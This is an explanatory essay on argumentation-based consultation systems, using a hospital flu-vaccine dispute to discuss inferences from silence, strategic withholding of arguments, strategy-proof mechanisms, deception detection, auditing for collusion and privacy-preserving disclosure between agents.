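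Lawyers conceal their aims too. In Prakken's example, a witness has testified that the suspect was at home with her. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, then whether the day in question fell in the summer holidays, and only then whether all students are away in summer. But a witness in court knows that the prosecutor wants to catch her out, and a judge can stop improper questions, whereas staff who chat with a friendly program about their workload have no such warning.

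Most of the benefit comes from the order of the topics, and a system can choose a gentle order without hiding what will follow. It could begin by saying that it would like to ask about the flu shot later, that the nurse can skip any question, and who will see her answers. Then it could start with staffing. Some people would become guarded or leave at once, so the hospital would learn less, but an employer should accept that loss. A clinic might reasonably wait a few minutes before mentioning loneliness, but it should tell the patient why it is asking before it records the answer. In either setting, a plain refusal should close the topic permanently, whatever the estimated score.

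### What a listener can infer from silence

A system that accepts a refusal still needs a rule for what to infer from it. Economists have studied this question in markets where a seller knows a product's quality and can choose whether to reveal it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if sellers can prove quality cheaply, buyers should infer the worst quality from silence.

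Suppose that a seller's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and that buyers assume a silent seller has the average quality of all silent sellers. If every seller stays silent, that average is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by revealing their quality, which lowers the average for the rest to 2. Sellers with a 3 then gain by revealing theirs, and the average falls to 1.5. Sellers with a 2 then do the same, and only those with a 1 remain silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

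The unravelling argument does not hold for the consultation, because it needs several conditions that the hospital does not meet. The nurse cannot prove without help that the vaccine is spoiled, giving her reason would end a friendship, and she may not care how the system evaluates her reasons. If the argument did hold, it would justify the harshest rule, since anyone with a good reason against B would give it and those who refuse would have the worst reasons or none.

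Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, pointed out in 1985 that listeners may also not know whether the speaker has anything to disclose. Suppose that half the sellers in the example never learn their own quality, and that buyers cannot tell which half. The uninformed sellers have to stay silent, and their average quality is 3. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent too without being identified. The average quality of all silent sellers is (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7, or about 2.57, so a seller with a 2 gains by saying nothing, while a seller with a 3 still speaks. Unravelling stops there, and buyers can no longer infer from silence that a seller has the lowest quality.

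The argument that silence signals bad news can fail even when everybody has something to disclose. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested it in a laboratory with 324 people, who played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

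| Sender's number | Share of senders who reported it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 44.5% |
| 3 | more than 80% |
| 4 or 5 | more than 90% |

If unravelling had been complete, every sender with a 2 would have reported it, and receivers would have guessed 1 after silence. Instead, receivers who got no feedback guessed 2.243 on average if they kept the same role throughout, and 2.283 if they sometimes played the sender, so playing the sender did not make people more suspicious. The reporting rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged about 1.7, so these guesses were too high, and senders with a 2 were right to keep quiet. Learning the true number after every round lowered the average guess after silence to 1.897 and eventually brought behaviour into line with the theory. Telling people late in the session how often senders had reported each number did not have the same effect.

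*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes the same pattern in experiments with a single relevant attribute, where senders often withhold bad news and receivers are too optimistic about what is withheld. These findings don't establish that people reading a consultation will also give silent objectors too much credit, because Jin and colleagues deliberately removed every innocent reason for silence. Their senders always had a number, could report it at no cost, and had nothing private at stake. A hospital also rarely gets the kind of feedback that corrected the receivers, because it seldom learns what a silent person had in mind.

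### Putting numbers on a refusal

Bayes' rule shows how much the hospital should conclude from a refusal. Let p be the probability that the nurse has a good reason before anyone asks, s the share of people with a good reason who state it, and m the share of people without one who offer something anyway. Then

P(good reason | silence) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − m)).

The table starts from p = 0.5.

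| People with a good reason who state it | People without one who offer something | Probability of a good reason after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.54 |

If most people with a good reason speak up, silence is strong evidence that the nurse has none. If only 30% do, silence lowers the probability that she has one from 0.50 to 0.41, which is hardly enough to justify treating her differently from someone nobody has asked. In the last row, silence raises the probability, because people without a good reason are more inclined to invent one than people with a good reason are to reveal it. That could happen when the good reasons are mostly embarrassing or confidential.

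The hospital cannot calculate s from its own records, because it does not know which of the silent people had a reason. It could ask an independent interviewer to talk to a sample of them in confidence and report only the totals. The resulting estimate of s would apply only to the setting in which the hospital first asked. People who would not write a reason on a signed form may give it to an occupational health doctor, so s might be 30% for the form and 80% for the doctor.

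Because of the doctor's higher rate, a nurse who stays silent in both settings looks much less likely to have a good reason after the second refusal than after the first, although her reason has not changed. If the hospital offers a confidential channel, it should therefore also promise not to treat anyone worse for not using it.

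## Dealing with participants who withhold arguments to win

A participant who wants to win can answer every question truthfully and leave out whatever would help the other side. Suppose the nurse sits on the staff council and wants A to be accepted, so that staff do not need flu shots. She went to a briefing on how flu spreads by touch, so she knows D, which nobody else has heard of. Her colleagues have put forward B and C. If she mentions D, A is rejected, but if she keeps quiet, C defeats B and A is accepted. A refusal to answer would be visible, but nothing in the record looks odd here, because she has given a reason for every opinion she stated.

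### Disputes as games with private arguments

Researchers call such behaviour "strategic argumentation". Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, defines it for argument graphs as a game between a proponent, who wants a particular argument to be labelled "in", and an opponent, who wants to prevent that. Some arguments are common knowledge, and each player has private ones. The players take turns, starting with the proponent. In each turn, a player must add private arguments to the common ones so that the resulting labelling gives the outcome that player wants. A player who cannot do this loses. Players cannot retract arguments.

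The flu dispute becomes such a game if the proponent holds A and C and the opponent holds B and D. They play A, B, C and D in turn, and the proponent loses because he has no arguments left. If he also held X, the argument from last winter's ward figures, he could then play it to defeat B and win.

Each disclosure can also give the other side material for a new attack. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013) borrow a courtroom example in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*. The prosecutor says the police found the suspect's ID card near the scene of a murder, and the suspect replies that someone had stolen it. Later he says he was at a facility at the time of the murder. That facility admits nobody without an ID card, so his alibi undermines his claim that the card was stolen. The prosecutor could not have made this attack before the suspect mentioned the facility.

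Governatori and colleagues also give a small formal example in which a player who reveals everything loses a thesis that he could have defended. Their players exchange rules instead of whole arguments. With flu content added, everybody knows that staff are much exposed to flu, that this year's vaccine comes from a new supplier, and that the wards are short of staff. A doctor wants to establish that staff should have the shot, and a council member opposes her. Their private rules are:

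1. Doctor: if staff are much exposed, they should have the shot.
2. Doctor: if the vaccine comes from the new supplier, it is a stronger vaccine.
3. Doctor: if it is a stronger vaccine, staff should have it.
4. Council member: if it is a stronger vaccine, more people will need a day off afterwards.
5. Council member: if more people need a day off and the wards are short of staff, staff should not have the shot.

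If the doctor plays only rule 1, her thesis follows. The council member cannot use rules 4 and 5, because nobody has established that the vaccine is stronger. If the doctor plays all three of her rules, she establishes it herself, and rule 5 now opposes rules 1 and 3. In this logic, two conflicting rules block each other unless one has priority, so the thesis no longer follows. (The formal game asks more of the council member, who has to prove the opposite thesis. For that, rule 5 would need priority over both of the doctor's rules.)

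A player sometimes has to say more to win. In another of their examples, the opponent can derive a damaging fact and the proponent has a private rule that blocks it. The proponent's main rule succeeds only together with the blocking rule. He can hold the blocking rule back until he needs it if the dispute has several turns, but he has to include it if each side makes a single written submission.

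### Why a hard problem gives little protection

At each turn, a player must find a set of private rules that restores the desired conclusion. Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the number of possible sets, since working out what follows from any one of them takes only linear time. Maher proves that the problem is also NP-complete for players who add whole arguments under the grounded labelling.

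The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly, but this gives a hospital hardly any protection against manipulation. A player with three private rules has eight possible selections, and a player with ten has 1,024, which a laptop can test in a moment. A worst-case result also does not show that typical large disputes are hard. Honest participants have to solve the same problem to find a reply, so the difficulty hinders them too.

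The proof also concerns a player who must find something to say. The nurse, however, gains by withholding D, and to do that she only needs to notice that D hurts her side.

### Making it pointless to hide an argument

A builder can try to choose rules under which no participant gains by hiding an argument. This is an example of mechanism design, which Rahwan and Larson (2009) describe as designing the rules of a game so that self-interested agents behave in some desirable way, such as telling the truth. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) introduced this approach to argument graphs. In that paper's setup, all participants report their sets of arguments at the same time, and the system pools the reports and applies the grounded labelling. Participants may leave arguments out but may not invent them. An outside verifier checks whether each person could really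 make the arguments they report and excludes anyone caught making one up.

The system is "strategy-proof" if every participant does at least as well by reporting everything as by reporting anything else, whatever the others report. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, work out when this holds for participants who each care about one "focal" argument. Let H be the set of arguments that a participant holds, f her focal argument, O any set of arguments that the others might report, and G(...) the set of arguments that the grounded labelling marks "in". The system is strategy-proof exactly when, for every participant, every O and every subset S of H,

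if f is not in G(H ∪ O), then f is not in G((H without S) ∪ O).

In words, if a participant loses by reporting everything, she must also lose however much she leaves out. The flu dispute supplies cases on both sides:

| Who holds what | Focal arguments | Can hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds A and C, another B and D | A for the first, B for the second | No |
| The nurse holds A and D, and two others hold B and C | A for the nurse, B and C for the others | Yes, the nurse gains by hiding D |
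| The nurse also holds X | The same | No, because X puts B out and A is in either way |

The exact condition is awkward to check because it covers every possible report, so Rahwan and colleagues give a simpler test. The system is strategy-proof if no path with an odd number of attacks leads from an argument a participant holds to her own focal argument. Such a path means that the argument may hurt her. In the first row of the table, C reaches A in two attacks and D reaches B in two, so the test is met. In the second row, D reaches A in three attacks, so the test fails. The third row also fails because of an odd path, but it still meets the exact condition, so the test is sufficient but not necessary.

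Rahwan and colleagues say that someone in the nurse's position contradicts herself, because one of her arguments indirectly defeats another. That seems harsh, because anyone who knows a subject well will know some facts that count against their own side, and these are the people it is most important to hear from in a consultation.

Whether participants benefit from hiding arguments also depends on what they want. In the 2008 paper, each wants as many of her own arguments as possible to be accepted, like a politician who loses face with every rejected claim. Hiding arguments then never helps if nobody holds two arguments with an odd path of attacks from one to the other. Rahwan and Larson present this condition as both necessary and sufficient, but their proof of necessity relies on one particular graph, and the flu graph is a counterexample. The nurse with A and D violates the condition,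 yet hiding D would only exchange one accepted argument for another. Hiding D would help her if she had a second argument that B attacks, because she would then get two accepted arguments instead of one.

The guarantee is much harder to obtain without the verifier. If participants can also lie, the simple test also requires that no argument a participant does not hold defends her focal argument, directly or indirectly. X defends A by attacking B, so anyone who wants A and does not have the ward figures can gain by inventing them. The hospital has to check such figures before it uses them.

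Pan, Larson and Rahwan show that when a graph has several preferred extensions, no unbiased way of choosing one is strategy-proof in general. Methods for combining whole labellings have a similar weakness, since for most of the kinds of preference that Awad and colleagues studied, a participant can sometimes gain by submitting an insincere labelling.

A hospital cannot run either test on arguments it has never heard of, and one new argument can create an odd path. But it can remove particular incentives to hide arguments. If its infection-control team always reports what it knows about how flu spreads, D will be in the graph whatever the nurse does, so she gains nothing by hiding it. The most practical lesson of this theory is probably to ask a neutral expert for the arguments each side would prefer to omit.

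### Guessing what the other side knows

A participant deciding what to leave out has to guess how the others could use it. The doctor could safely have mentioned the stronger vaccine if she had known that the council member had nothing to say about days off. Such a guess is called an opponent model, and a bad one can do harm. *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) analyses a simple case in which a persuader asserts its beliefs one at a time, in a fixed order. After each assertion, the listener honestly indicates whether she now accepts the topic. The persuader's model is a list of belief sets that the listener might have, and it is accurate if her real set is on the list.

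Suppose a program wants to convince the nurse of B. It can assert D, and then W: last winter's vaccine was a poor match for the virus, so the ward figures show little about this year's. The nurse has two objections to B, namely C and X. D answers C, and W answers X. The program's model has only one entry, a nurse whose sole objection is C. Black and Hunter compare three kinds of persuader, which would behave as follows:

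| Persuader | How it uses the model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Ignores it and stops only when it has nothing left to assert | Asserts D, then W, and succeeds |
| Basic | Adds its own assertions to every entry, and stops when no entry leaves any hope | Asserts D, then W, and succeeds |
| Smart | Also deletes entries that conflict with the listener's answers | Asserts D, then gives up |

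The smart persuader predicts that D will convince the nurse. When D fails to do so, the program deletes its only entry. This leaves no possible listener to convince, so the program stops one assertion too early.

Black and Hunter prove that if the model is accurate, all three persuaders succeed in the same cases. The only benefit of using the model is then to shorten dialogues that cannot succeed, and the smart persuader stops first. For instance, if the nurse's real objection were an allergy and the model included that possibility, the smart persuader would stop after D rather than argue pointlessly about last winter.

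With an inaccurate model, the exhaustive persuader may succeed where the basic persuader, the smart persuader or both fail, and the reverse never happens. The basic persuader wrongly gives up exactly when it reaches a point where nothing it has left to assert could convince any listener in its model, but a later assertion would have convinced the real listener. The smart persuader makes the same mistake when nothing it has left could convince any listener it has not yet deleted from its model, even if a deleted listener would have kept the basic persuader going.

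These results concern only the decision to stop. A program that also uses its model to choose what to say may gain more, as the persuasion experiment by Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg suggests. But an undisclosed argument can make the model inaccurate, so a builder should change what the smart persuader does when its list is empty. An empty list means that the nurse fits none of the program's expectations, so the program should then ask whether she has another reason against B.

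Black and Hunter also assume that the listener never pretends. A council member who wanted to waste the program's time could keep saying "not convinced" after B became acceptable to her. The smart persuader would then delete the correct entry from an accurate list.

### Catching an omission during the dialogue

In *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, Takahashi and Yokohama use opponent models as grounds for accusing participants of hiding something. Each participant has her own argument graph and a prediction of the other's. An argument is "dishonest" if the speaker's own graph does not label it "in", even if the graph leaves it undecided. The nurse's assertion of A is dishonest because her own graph contains D, which makes A "out". An argument is "suspicious" if it is not "in" in the listener's prediction of the speaker's graph. An honest argument can therefore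 be suspicious, and a dishonest one may not be.

A listener who suspects that the speaker is hiding an objection to her argument can name that objection. The speaker must immediately give an "excuse", which is a counterargument to the objection. If she has none, the dialogue ends and she counts as dishonest.

In Takahashi and Yokohama's example, Alice wants Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory because Charlie is generous. She does not mention that Charlie is strict, although she knows that Bob dislikes strict professors. Bob knows that Charlie is strict and that Alice knows it too, so he accuses her of hiding it. The dialogue can continue in several ways:

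- Alice says that Charlie is not strict, because he gave her an excellent grade for a report that was not very good. Bob replies that quite a few students failed, which she also knew. She has no answer, and Bob has caught her.
- Alice admits that Charlie is strict but says that his connections will help Bob's career. She believes this, and it clears her.
- Alice claims that the failures are only a rumour and that the notice board showed everyone passing. She knows an argument against this too, but Bob does not know it. Her deception succeeds.

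Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a speaker whose argument is honest always has an honest excuse. They also show that any speaker, honest or not, can clear an argument of suspicion if she has an answer to everything the listener could raise. The method therefore works best against speakers who have not prepared.

The protection for honest speakers depends on the strong assumption that the speaker knows everything the listener thinks she knows. The listener's prediction can omit some of her knowledge, as long as everything it includes is correct. Suppose a manager believes that every nurse has read this year's storage log, and accuses one of hiding its contents. If she has never seen the log, she may have no answer, and the protocol would label her dishonest.

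*Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) starts from the weaknesses of an earlier detection method, which looks for contradictions in what a speaker has said. The method flags anyone who puts forward two arguments connected by an odd number of attacks. The paper tests it on the party game Mafia, in which a killer hides among civilians, one of whom may be a detective who knows everyone's role. The method wrongly flags a civilian who accuses one player and then, after hearing more, changes her mind and accuses another. It misses a killer who claims to be the detective and never contradicts himself. A liar can also announce a false attack between two of his arguments, so that dropping one for the other looks like an innocent change of mind.

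Arisaka and colleagues let the observer mark some arguments as facts that a particular player knows. If an argument without this status attacks a fact, the observer cancels or reverses the attack. The observer then works out which arguments the speaker should accept and compares them with what the speaker claims in public. For example, a detective who knows that the killer knows his own role recognises his false claim as soon as he makes it, while an ordinary civilian who hears the same conversation cannot tell that it is false. In their model, detecting a deception also lowers the observer's trust in the speaker, which can affect which arguments the observer accepts later.

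Most consultations have no detective. The closest substitute for her knowledge might be an attendance list from the briefing on how flu spreads, and even that does not prove that the nurse listened. Observers who know D have less need of detection because they can add D to the graph themselves. A is then labelled out whether or not the nurse was hiding anything. Proof that she hid D matters only for how far they trust her other claims. Neither method can find an argument that the observer has never heard of.

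### Auditing a dispute after it ends

An auditor can take more time than a participant and may have access to more documents. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) studies what an audit could reveal about two kinds of cheating. In espionage, a player secretly learns the other's private arguments. In collusion, both players agree in advance who will win and stage a dispute that produces that result.

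Maher's first example of collusion works in the flu dispute if the opponent has an extra argument, G, which attacks D on the grounds that staff always wear gloves, so touch does not matter. Normally the players would put forward A, B, C and D, and the opponent would win. If he wants to lose, he plays B and G together in his first turn. The proponent answers with C. D is useless because G has already defeated it, so the opponent can truthfully report that he has no effective move left.

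To make this harder, Maher proposes that players may make only minimal moves. A move is minimal if it achieves the player's outcome and no smaller part of it would. B alone was enough to put A out, so adding G breaks the rule. Maher proves that for every non-minimal move there is a minimal one that never leads to a worse result, so honest players lose nothing by complying. Requiring the fewest possible arguments would be unfair, because two arguments that each defeat one target may survive a reply that would defeat a single argument aimed at both.

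The table gives the cost of each task under the grounded labelling, and the private information that it requires.

| Task | Private arguments needed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a move achieved the player's outcome | None | in P |
| Check that a move was minimal | None | coNP-complete |
| Check that the loser had no move left | The loser's | coNP-complete |
| Stage a dispute with a chosen winner, using only minimal moves | Both players' | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
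| Find a strategy that uses stolen arguments to win against every reply | Both players' | PSPACE-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes the whole hierarchy. Maher calls a game "resistant" to a form of cheating if exploiting it is computationally harder than playing honestly. That is the case here if the levels of the hierarchy differ, as is commonly assumed. Under the stable semantics, which leaves no argument undecided, the original game was not resistant to collusion for some of the players' aims. The rule about minimal moves makes it resistant for all the aims Maher considers.

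As with the NP-completeness result, these are worst cases. Anyone can work out the trick with the gloves on paper, and the audit is just as manageable for small moves, because a move with two arguments has only three smaller parts to test, including the empty one. In a small dispute, the auditor's main difficulty is the third row. The auditor can test whether a move was minimal from the public record, but only the loser knows which arguments he had left. The organisers could ask both sides to deposit their arguments under seal before they start, but a player who planned to lose could still leave out his best one.

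Some collusion cannot be detected by auditing the moves. In another of Maher's examples, the opponent must choose between two replies, and which one wins depends on arguments he is not supposed to know. An honest player might choose either, so no fair rule can forbid the losing reply, and a player who chooses it on purpose will escape punishment.

### Choosing a method for the hospital

Maher's standard forbids unnecessary arguments, so it requires players to withhold whatever they do not need. The nurse who hides D complies with it fully. This suits lawyers, whose clients expect them to keep their best material private and try to win, but it is awkward for a consultation. Rahwan and Larson's mechanism has the opposite aim, which is to get every relevant argument into the graph. A builder has to decide which kind of dispute the system will handle before choosing how to police it.

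| Approach | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Knowledge of the possible attacks and of what each participant wants | Temptations created by arguments that nobody anticipated |
| Detection | Reliable knowledge of what the speaker knows | Arguments unknown to the observer, and speakers with a good excuse |
| Audit | A full record, and sometimes the players' unused arguments | Omissions that the rules allow, and collusion that looks like bad luck |

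Prevention is the best place for the hospital to start, because it does not require anyone to judge the nurse's motives. The hospital can ask neutral experts for the facts that each side would rather not mention, and it can lower the stakes. If the labelling alone decides whether shots become compulsory, everyone has a reason to be selective about what they add to the graph. They have less reason if the result is advice that a committee will check against other evidence.

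When participants detect a withheld argument, they should mostly respond by correcting the omission. A colleague who suspects that the nurse is hiding D can state D himself and ask what she thinks of it. He doesn't have to accuse her, and he does no harm if she forgot the briefing or has a personal reason for keeping quiet.

An audit is worth doing when the outcome binds people and the parties have lawyers or negotiators, for instance if the council and the hospital later argue over a vaccination clause in the staff contract. If both sides have agreed to disclose what they know, the auditor should ignore minimal moves and look for evidence that someone knew a relevant argument and left it out. Briefing notes and emails can supply that evidence, but they can also mislead, because an email that reached the nurse's inbox in October does not prove she remembered it in January.

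## Letting participants keep some reasons private

Some people have every right to withhold a reason. A nurse with an allergy does not have to share her medical history with her colleagues. A nurse who learned about the spoiled vaccine from a friend in the pharmacy cannot say so without getting the friend into trouble. The staff council may be willing to accept the shots in return for more night staff, but it would lose its bargaining power if it said so before the talks.

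Each participant needs to hide something different. The allergy itself is private. The hospital urgently needs to know the state of the refrigerator, so only the friend's name has to stay out of the record. The council's offer needs protection only until the two sides sign an agreement. In all three cases, the system should reach the same result as it would with full disclosure while revealing as little as possible. These two goals usually conflict, so the system has to trade one off against the other.

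### Putting a cost on each disclosure

Oren, Norman and Preece, in *Arguing with Confidential Information*, give an agent a cost for revealing each item of information and a value for winning, drawing or losing. On its turn, the agent chooses the move with the highest utility:

utility = value of the expected outcome − cost of everything that would then be public.

Suppose the nurse wants B to be out and can attack it with either of two arguments. Argument V is that she once had an allergic reaction to a flu shot, which is recorded in her medical record. Argument R is that this year's shot prevents few infections, according to public data. Her payoff is 10 if she wins and 0 if she loses, minus 5 for revealing V and 1 for revealing R.

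| She reveals | B | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | in | 0 |
| R | out | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| V | out | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| R and V | out | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The nurse reveals R, and her medical record stays private. Then a colleague points out that the public data cover only people over 80. This argument attacks R, so R is out and B is in again. Revealing R has already taken 1 from the nurse's total, whatever she does next. If she stays silent now, she ends with 0 − 1 = −1, while revealing V gives her 10 − 6 = 4, so she reveals V. If winning were worth only 4, revealing V would leave her with −2, and she would do better to stay silent and leave B in.

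She would have saved 1 by starting with V, but the agent looks only one move ahead. Oren and colleagues suggest lookahead and opponent models as extensions. (The example uses the grounded labelling. In their own logic, two contradictory conclusions cancel each other, so many disputes end in a draw.)

Their example is a government that wants to show that a site contains weapons of mass destruction. The government values winning at 100, but it values the secrecy of its spy satellites just as much. It therefore argues from news reports, then from factories and chemicals, and finally from smuggling, and it wins with a utility of 20. Its utility would have been 40 if its opponent had not mentioned medicine, which raised the loss from revealing the chemicals from 30 to 50. Under the formula, an agent loses utility for everything that is public, no matter who revealed it, and Oren and colleagues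 admit that this is counterintuitive. It makes more sense for the nurse. If a colleague reveals her allergy, the harm is done, and she loses nothing more by using V herself.

Costs can also apply to combinations of facts, because two facts that are harmless separately may identify someone together. For example, neither "somebody on ward 6 is allergic to the shot" nor "only one person on ward 6 has refused it" names anyone, but together they may reveal who has the allergy. Adding up the separate costs of the two facts would not account for this risk.

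*Loose Lips Sink Ships*, by Oren, Norman and Preece, describes a simpler version that just counts newly exposed facts and always ranks a win above a draw. It would rank V and R equally, since each exposes one fact. The paper's motivating example is a spying agency that can break common encryption. In court, the agency would try every other argument before revealing this ability, because people who learned of it would switch to stronger encryption.

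Neither version guarantees a sound result. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can win a dispute it would have lost if everybody had known everything. The formula also lets a council member hide D just to win, since she only has to give D a high cost. Only the nurse can judge how high the cost of revealing her medical record should be, and her list of costs should stay on her own device because it names what she wants to hide.

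### Revealing a fact only when the other side needs it

*Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) breaks disclosure into smaller steps. In its example, Belle and Cadence both want a priority seat on public transport. They agree that an older person has a better claim than a younger one and that a more serious health condition outweighs age, but neither knows the other's age or health.

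Belle can therefore only raise a hypothesis, such as "I may be older than you, I am 60." The rules require her to include her own age, because otherwise the two could exchange hypotheses forever without revealing anything. Cadence knows her own age, so she can now check the hypothesis without telling Belle anything. If Cadence is older, she can reveal her age to prove it. Or she can keep her age private and raise a hypothesis about health, which requires her to reveal her condition.

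Each argument has a privacy cost, and each person has a budget that the total cost of the arguments she uses may not exceed. The loser of a dispute either has no argument left and accepts the result, or has one that would exceed her budget and concedes while still believing that she should have won. Raymond and colleagues call the second ending subjectively unfair. It is objectively unfair if the outcome differs from the one that complete information would have produced.

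The order of disclosures can decide who wins. Suppose the nurse and a colleague both want the one post that does not require a flu shot, and medical reasons outrank length of service. The nurse has a disclosure budget of 5. Revealing her 20 years of service would use 1, and revealing her allergy would use all 5. Her colleague opens with "I may have served longer, 12 years."

- If the nurse makes the cheapest reply, she reveals her 20 years. Her colleague then mentions his mild asthma. The nurse's allergy is more serious, but revealing it would bring her total to 6, so she has to concede.
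- If she goes straight to the allergy, she spends 5. Her colleague compares it with his asthma, finds that he has no answer, and accepts the result.

Raymond and colleagues tested four ways of choosing a reply: at random, the one that uses the least of a limited budget for revealing arguments, the one that attacks the most other arguments ("offensive"), and the one that the fewest arguments attack ("defensive"). Each of their 1,900 trials had 50 simulated agents and a random set of rules with 50 arguments and about 400 attacks. Revealing an argument used between 1 and 20 points, and the budgets ranged from 0 to 59 points, so even the largest covered only five or six average arguments.

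With budgets near zero, all four strategies did about equally badly, because the agents could say almost nothing. As budgets grew, subjective unfairness fell to zero under every strategy. At any budget in between, the defensive strategy produced the least unfairness of both kinds. It also gave up less privacy than the others in about 10 million further dialogues that had no budget limit. Objective unfairness never quite disappeared, mainly because the standard for a correct outcome favoured whoever was defending the status quo.

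They then simulated 16 speedboats, eight from each direction, that had to settle who had right of way. The boats could argue from 13 properties, including a sick passenger (cost 10) and an undercover mission (cost 20). Sensitive facts took longer to clear for release, so the losing boat turned later when the dispute had a higher total cost. With a combined budget of 60, a dispute with a total cost of 20 left 700 metres for the turn, and one with a total cost of 50 left only 250.

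With the speedboats, choosing the least private reply did worst on every measure, including the smoothness of the ride, although it had beaten random choice under the random rules. Strong arguments now tended to be more private, so boats wasted time on weak ones first. The offensive and defensive strategies almost eliminated subjective unfairness. A hospital is probably more like the speedboats than the random rules, since medical reasons are both the strongest and the most private.

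The experiments counted a dispute as subjectively unfair when a simulated agent ran out of budget. They did not measure how fair anyone felt the outcome was, and real people may also resent losing because they lack arguments. The simulated agents also never lied and agreed on the rules. Still, a consultation could usefully record "conceded" separately from "convinced". The nurse would have to agree to this, because her colleagues could tell from "conceded" that she has another reason.

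### Releasing information in stages

People often have to negotiate about privacy itself. A group photo, for example, belongs in a sense to everyone in it, and they may disagree about posting it. In *An Argumentation Approach for Resolving Privacy Disputes*, Kökciyan, Yaglikci and Yolum (2016) let software agents argue on their users' behalf about whether to share such content. But if an agent explains why its user objects, it may reveal what she wanted to hide.

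Di Scala and Yolum (2023), in *PACCART*, describe an agent that controls what it gives away in these disputes. It has three settings:

- **Scope** is how much the agent puts forward in one turn. It can use every helpful argument at once or only the shortest.
- **Division** sorts the user's information into levels, from the least to the most sensitive. The agent uses up one level before it opens the next.
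- **Dedication** is the chance that the agent opens the next level when the current one is empty. Otherwise it gives up the dispute.

Suppose the hospital wants to post a photo from vaccination day in which the nurse is the only person without a "vaccinated" sticker. Her agent could first say that she was on her break, then that she does not want strangers to know where she works, and finally that the missing sticker points to her allergy. With three levels and a dedication of 50%, the chance that the agent reaches the allergy is at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Dividing the reasons into more levels makes the agent less likely to reach the last one. At a dedication of 75%, the chance is 42% with four levels and 7.5% with ten.

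Di Scala and Yolum ran 1,280,000 simulated disputes between 80 combinations of these settings. A smaller scope improved both concealment and the share of disputes won, perhaps because an agent that says less offers fewer points to attack. With finer division or lower dedication, agents concealed more but lost more disputes. Agents that never went beyond the first level lost many more disputes than those with a dedication of 25%, and concealed little more.

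A second simulation used settings matched to five kinds of user, who differed in how much they knew and cared about privacy. An agent without such settings won 18.5% of its disputes and concealed 66% of its information, and the average of these two rates was about 0.42. For the five personalised agents, the average was between 0.6 and 0.7. The agent for the most privacy-minded users concealed the most and won the least.

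They also surveyed people about the design and got 105 usable responses. On a scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), the basic agent scored 2.857 and the full version, which also lets agents work in teams and explain their actions, scored 3.467. Concealment alone scored 2.943, so it accounts for little of the gain. When respondents reconsidered the basic agent at the end, its score fell to 2.362. Respondents had only read descriptions of the agent, so their trust is not evidence that it keeps secrets.

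It seems wrong to let a random number decide whether an agent reveals sensitive medical information, such as an allergy, to the user's employer. A builder can keep the levels but should let the user lock some or require the agent to get her permission before opening one. The simulations also rewarded agents for winning, whether or not they deserved to.

### Separate stores for private and shared arguments

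All these methods need a place to keep an argument until its owner decides what to do with it. In *Strategic and private reasoning with the concurrent (timed) language for argumentation*, Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi (2026) work on this problem in a programming language for agents that argue at the same time. The agents communicate through a shared argument graph. They can add, remove or check for arguments and attacks, and test whether an argument has a given label.

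A private store gives an agent its own graph, which the others cannot read. The nurse's agent could keep V there and compute the labels both on the shared graph, where B is in, and with V added, where B is out. The comparison would show that V is worth revealing if nothing else defeats B. In the timed language, a check can also wait for a limited period. The agent could wait a week for colleagues to add a public objection such as R, and ask the nurse about V only if none appeared or the objection failed.

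The store controls who can read an argument but not when a participant releases it, so a builder still needs a rule for that, such as one based on disclosure costs. Whoever runs the computer can also read what is stored on it, so the nurse's secret is protected from the hospital only if the nurse's store is on a machine that the hospital does not control.

### Making a joint decision without stating private concerns

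Gao, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Argumentation-Based Multi-Agent Decision Making with Privacy Preserved*, consider people who want to cooperate but have concerns they would rather not mention. Alice and Bob want to spend the day together. Alice prefers the ballet and Bob prefers football. Alice is privately worried that Bob's ex-wife will be at the ballet. However, Bob's daughter Caroline has told her that she is going hiking with her mother, and Alice does not mind repeating that. The protocol runs as follows:

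1. Alice starts with the ballet, her favourite. She looks for the smallest set of arguments that defends it and discloses only the part she is willing to share, which is that Caroline is hiking.
2. Bob has seen Caroline's post from the ballet hall, so he discloses that. Alice has no answer, and the ballet is no longer a workable choice for her.
3. Alice tries football. Her worry there is the weather, and the forecast is sunny. Nobody can attack the forecast, so she proposes football.
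4. Bob checks football in the same way and accepts it. If he had found no workable choice, he would have sent the decision back to Alice.

Alice never mentions the ex-wife. Gao and colleagues prove that the protocol always ends, that any plan it returns meets everyone's constraints, and that no other workable plan would suit every participant better.

However, the protocol can miss a plan that exists. Suppose there is an objection to Alice's choice and an answer to that objection, and Bob knows a fact that defeats both. The choice is then sound because the objection has failed, but the protocol rejects the choice because it tests only the answer.

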